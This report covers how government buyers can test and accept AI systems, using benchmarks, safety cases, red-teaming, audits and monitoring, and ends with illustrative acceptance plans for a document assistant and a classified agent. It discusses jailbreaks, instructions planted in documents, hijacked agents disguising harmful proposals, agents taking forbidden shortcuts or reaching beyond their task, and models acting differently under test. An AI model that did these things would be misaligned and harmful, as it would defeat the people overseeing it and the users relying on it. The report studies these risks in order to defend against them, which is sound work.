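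In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that elected bodies, regulators and experts should decide how much risk is acceptable for a particular use, and that engineers should then show that a particular system stays within that limit. Aviation regulators work this way when they approve an aircraft design against specific requirements. A general benchmark isn't tied to a particular use, so it can't show that a system is fit for one.

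They illustrate the gap with *safety integrity levels*, which engineers use to state how often a protective function, such as an emergency shutdown, may fail when needed. The limit is 1% to 10% of the time at level 1, the lowest, and each higher level cuts that range by a factor of ten, down to 0.001% to 0.01% at level 4. A model that fails 3% of attacks would be at level 1. The comparison is loose because attackers choose how to test a model's refusals, whereas a reactor overheats by accident. But it shows that a 97% pass rate is far below what engineers expect of equipment that protects lives.

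Khlaaf's claim about the four models is a judgement based on public information, not a test result. It is convincing for a system that recommends targets, but less so for an assistant that summarises meeting notes, which doesn't need to be as reliable as a reactor shutdown system. Khlaaf and the Federation of American Scientists agree that thresholds should depend on the mission, but disagree about whether benchmarks and red-teaming can show that a system meets them. Khlaaf and Myers West call these methods "a weak substitute" for established military testing, which ranges from war games and simulations to exercises with live forces.

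### Four uses of a score

Pass rates are useful for **rejecting weak candidates**, because very low scores tend to reflect real weakness. Suppose a test has 300 independent forbidden goals and the buyer requires a model to pass on at least 90% of them. A model whose true pass rate is 80% has almost no chance of meeting that threshold, and one whose true rate is 95% almost always will. A model at 88% will meet it about one time in six, so the buyer shouldn't conclude much from a score close to the threshold. Later tests can catch a weak model that passes, but a good model that is wrongly rejected won't be tested again. The buyer should therefore test each model with its intended system prompt and filters.

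**Detecting regressions after an update** is probably the best use of a pass rate, because the buyer can compare the same prompts before and after. Suppose failures rise from 50 to 70 on a battery of 1,000 prompts. If the two runs used unrelated prompts, a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. But if the runs used the same prompts, and 30 went from pass to fail while 10 went from fail to pass, chance would produce such an uneven split only about once in 450 updates, assuming the prompts are independent. People then need to check only those 40 changed verdicts to make sure that the model got worse and the judge didn't just misread its new style.

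A pass rate can be used to **enforce a contract** if the contract specifies every important detail of the test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists what an evaluator should record about the tested configuration, including whether the tester used the raw programming interface or a finished assistant. A contract needs the same detail. It also needs a margin for chance, since a vendor whose true pass rate is exactly 95% would score below 95% about half the time. With 1,000 independent goals, a penalty only for scores below 93.9% would apply to that vendor about 5% of the time.

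A penalty also gives the vendor a reason to train the model specifically to pass the test battery. Carro and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The buyer can keep the prompts secret, but the vendor may then dispute a score it can't check. An independent laboratory could hold the prompts and settle such disputes.

**Granting final approval** is a bad use of a pass rate. The approving official accepts the risk of the whole system, so a high pass rate isn't enough to justify approval, though a low one can be enough to refuse a model. *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition* (Mayer, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) treats lack of toxicity as one quality to test alongside fairness, security, robustness and the correctness of the output.

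### Evidence that fills the gaps

| Evidence | What it adds | Main cost | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret test data | A score the vendor couldn't train for | Writing, labelling and replacing the data | New kinds of attack |
| Open-ended expert attack on the full system | Failures that nobody had listed | Hundreds of hours of scarce expertise | Attackers with more time or skill |
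| Safety case | An argument that connects the tests to the decision | Months of writing and review | Hazards the writers didn't think of |
| Limits on access and tools | A cap on the damage from any failure | A less useful system | Misuse of the access that remains |
| Supervised trial | Errors in real work with real staff | Staff do much of the work twice | Rare failures and patient attackers |
| Monitoring and incident reports | Changes and attacks after launch | Permanent staff and sensitive logs | Harm done before anyone notices |
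| Independent audit | A check on the vendor's claims and procedures | Fees and access to confidential material | Whatever changes after the audit |

In July 2026, NIST started the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on hidden data. According to NIST's *FAQs*, developers can volunteer models, and other organisations can supply a private dataset with a task. NIST then runs leading models on the data. A department could in principle supply anonymised case files and learn which models summarise them best without running the test itself. NIST protects what it receives as controlled unclassified information, so AITE wouldn't suit classified files.

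The programme currently accepts very few outside tests. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes three tasks, with 641, 10,000 and 3,000 trials, and none covers toxicity, jailbreaks or hijacking. A department can copy the method, but it can't yet use the results to choose a document assistant. It could also build its own assessment. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes NIST's draft four-stage method for designing tests around an organisation's needs.

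Experts should attack the complete system, with its filters, documents and staff. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that in cybersecurity, a red-team exercise also tests whether the organisation detects the attack and responds. A department could run the exercise without telling most of its security staff and record how long they take to notice.

**A safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. This is close to the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through one for an imaginary AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm:

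1. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests.
2. Each member of a red team tries to get them answered, and the developer records how many succeed as the hours pass.
3. A separate team measures how much time an attacker loses when the operator bans an account, and the developer adds that time to the total.
4. A model of attackers' behaviour turns the hours into an estimate of risk, based on how long novices are willing to keep trying.
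5. The red team carries on after launch, and the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access before the estimate crosses a set limit.

The fourth step shows what hours of expert effort mean in practice. Suppose a harmful project takes 300 hours without AI and 200 with an unprotected assistant. If an attacker has to spend 120 hours getting past the safeguards, the assistant no longer saves any time.

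Clymer and colleagues also list the conditions the argument depends on. The test requests must resemble real ones, the tested safeguards must be no stronger than the deployed ones, the red team must be more capable than the attackers, and the model must behave the same way in tests as in use. The attackers they consider are novices with less than $30,000. A department facing a foreign intelligence service would find it very hard to assemble a red team more capable than its attackers.

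Writers can also make a weak safety case look strong. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate numerical confidence scores to create an illusion of rigour. It recommends recording each *defeater*, a reason the argument might be wrong, and justifying every decision to dismiss one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds that the safety cases drafted by AI alignment researchers have significant limitations compared with practice in established safety engineering. Khlaaf and Myers West add that a safety case should show that a system meets a limit set by someone other than the vendor making the case.

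**Limits on access and tools** can remove a risk that no set of tests could rule out. If a document assistant can open only the files that its user may already read, a jailbreak can't make it reveal any others. The department then relies on ordinary access controls, which engineers know how to test. An instruction planted in a file can still slant a summary, and staff may find the restricted assistant much less useful.

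Supervised trials test people as well as the model, so they can reveal mistakes in human oversight that a test of the model alone can't. The Federation of American Scientists describes a Pentagon research programme on autonomous air combat in which expert test pilots often overrode the AI too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. Office staff may make the opposite mistake and approve whatever a fluent assistant suggests.

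**Monitoring** has the least settled methods. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops and 87 papers for NIST. They divide monitoring into six questions: whether the system still does its job, whether the service stays up, how well it works for people, whether it resists attack, whether it follows the rules, and how it affects society. They found repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring. Nobody has settled how often to check a system or how much of that to automate. Organisations also share too little information about incidents, so one department may not hear about an attack that has already worked on another.

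**Independent audit** covers the developer's security, staff and decisions as well as its model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They regard level 1 as the peak of current practice, and at the lower levels auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet, so buyers of an agent for classified work can't currently get the level of assurance they would want.

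Brundage and colleagues also warn that some findings can become misleading within days or weeks. They want governments to require audits when purchasing AI systems, with the strictest rules for areas such as health and defence. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from such a rule. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says outside assessments can complement developers' internal safety processes but not replace them. That is reasonable, though it also suits companies that don't want outsiders to have a veto.

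### Penetration testing as a precedent

Cloud authorisation already depends partly on experts who attack a live system. FedRAMP's guidance on penetration tests covers the threats to consider, the rules of engagement, the schedule and assessor staffing. *A Breakdown of FedRAMP Penetration Test Guidance 3.0* (2022), by the FedRAMP assessor Schellman, describes six routes of attack that testers must try. According to the security-testing company Synack, providers on FedRAMP's established track repeat the test every year and are reassessed after a significant change. GSA's *Conducting Penetration Test Exercises* (2024) requires testers to attack the system in actual use, so that the results reflect its real risks.

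AI buyers could adopt nearly all of this, along with the way penetration testers report results. A tester who finds a way into a database reports it as a flaw that someone has to fix or formally accept, however many other attempts failed. A 97% pass rate combines failures and successes into one average, so it doesn't show which flaws need to be fixed or accepted.

The comparison between cloud services and language models fails in three places. First, engineers can usually fix a vulnerability in a server and confirm that the same attack no longer works, but training a model to resist one jailbreak may leave it open to a reworded version or weaken it elsewhere. Second, a cloud service has a limited number of accounts, servers and connections to examine, while an attacker can phrase a request to a model in almost unlimited ways. Third, under FedRAMP's 2026 rules, assessors must check every written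 requirement and may not enforce unwritten ones. This protects vendors from arbitrary demands, but a written list of attacks on language models could be out of date before the agency finished approving it.

### An acceptance plan for the document assistant

The following plan and its numbers are illustrations. Imagine a department whose staff want summaries of internal files and of emails from the public.

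| Test | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Staff accounts with different clearances ask for restricted files | No restricted text in any reply |
| 300 harmful requests in a fixed battery, with people checking every flagged reply | At least 95% of requests handled safely |
| 500 lawful but sensitive requests written by staff | At least 97% answered |
| 600 varied documents containing hostile instructions | The assistant obeys none |
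| 1,000 summaries of real documents, which specialists compare with the originals | At most four serious errors |
| Five experts attack for 40 hours each from an ordinary staff account | No access beyond that account's permissions, and a fix and retest for anything else they find |

A serious error is one that could change an official's decision. Four serious errors in 1,000 summaries keeps the upper 95% confidence limit just below 1%. To pass reliably, a model needs a true error rate well below 1%. At 0.5% it would fail more than half the time, and at 0.2% it would pass about 95% of the time. At 20 minutes per summary, the specialists would need about 330 hours. This is probably the most expensive test in the plan, and the most useful to the department for judging how well the assistant does its job.

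The assistant can read only what its user can read, and it can't send messages or open links. Each summary links to the passages it relies on. Officials must read the original before deciding anything against a person. The department starts with 100 staff for eight weeks, then widens access if the trial produces no leak and no unexplained pattern of errors.

After launch, specialists check 200 random summaries a month. Four or more errors trigger a full retest, because that many would turn up in fewer than 1% of months if the true error rate were 0.4%. If the rate rises to 3%, each month's check has about an 85% chance of triggering a retest. The department also retests after a change to the model, system prompt, filters or document sources, after a new attack succeeds on a similar assistant, and once a year in any case. If a leak is confirmed, the department suspends the assistant at once.

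### An acceptance plan for the classified agent

This plan, also an illustration, assumes that someone will eventually hijack the agent, so its most important test measures how much damage a hijacked agent could do.

| Test | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Testers take control of the agent and do as much harm as its permissions allow | No data leaves the network, no record changes without human approval, and staff can reverse everything else |
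| 59 independent expert campaigns of 40 hours each, with inside knowledge | No campaign makes the agent attempt a listed serious harm |
| 300 varied, impossible tasks, each with a forbidden shortcut within reach | The agent never takes the shortcut |
| 100 harmful proposals mixed in with ordinary ones awaiting approval | Reviewers stop at least 95 |
| A fixed battery of jailbreaks and planted instructions | No worse than the previous version |

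The 59 campaigns would take 2,360 hours, well over a year's work for one person. If none succeeded, the upper 95% confidence limit on such attackers' success rate would be about 5%. Reviewers who stopped 95 of the 100 harmful proposals might still miss up to about 10% of similar ones. Multiplying these 5% and 10% limits gives 0.5%, which would correspond to safety integrity level 2. But an attacker good enough to hijack the agent would probably also disguise the agent's harmful proposals well, so the true risk could be much higher.

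For the first three months, the agent can only read files and propose actions, which people carry out. After that, the department allows it to make changes one type at a time, starting with those that are easy to undo. The agent can open at most 200 files per task and cannot alter its own logs. Someone with the authority to stop it is on duty at all times.

If the agent tries to reach anything outside its task, that person stops it, and it stays off until investigators know why it did so. The approval lapses after six months, or sooner if the agent gets a new model version, tool or permission, or if the same model is involved in a serious incident elsewhere.

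Current models might well fail the expert campaigns, since no model in the Gray Swan competition resisted every attack. If they do, the department should take tools away until a hijacked agent could no longer cause the listed harms, and run the tests again. If the agent is then too limited to be useful, the department shouldn't deploy it.
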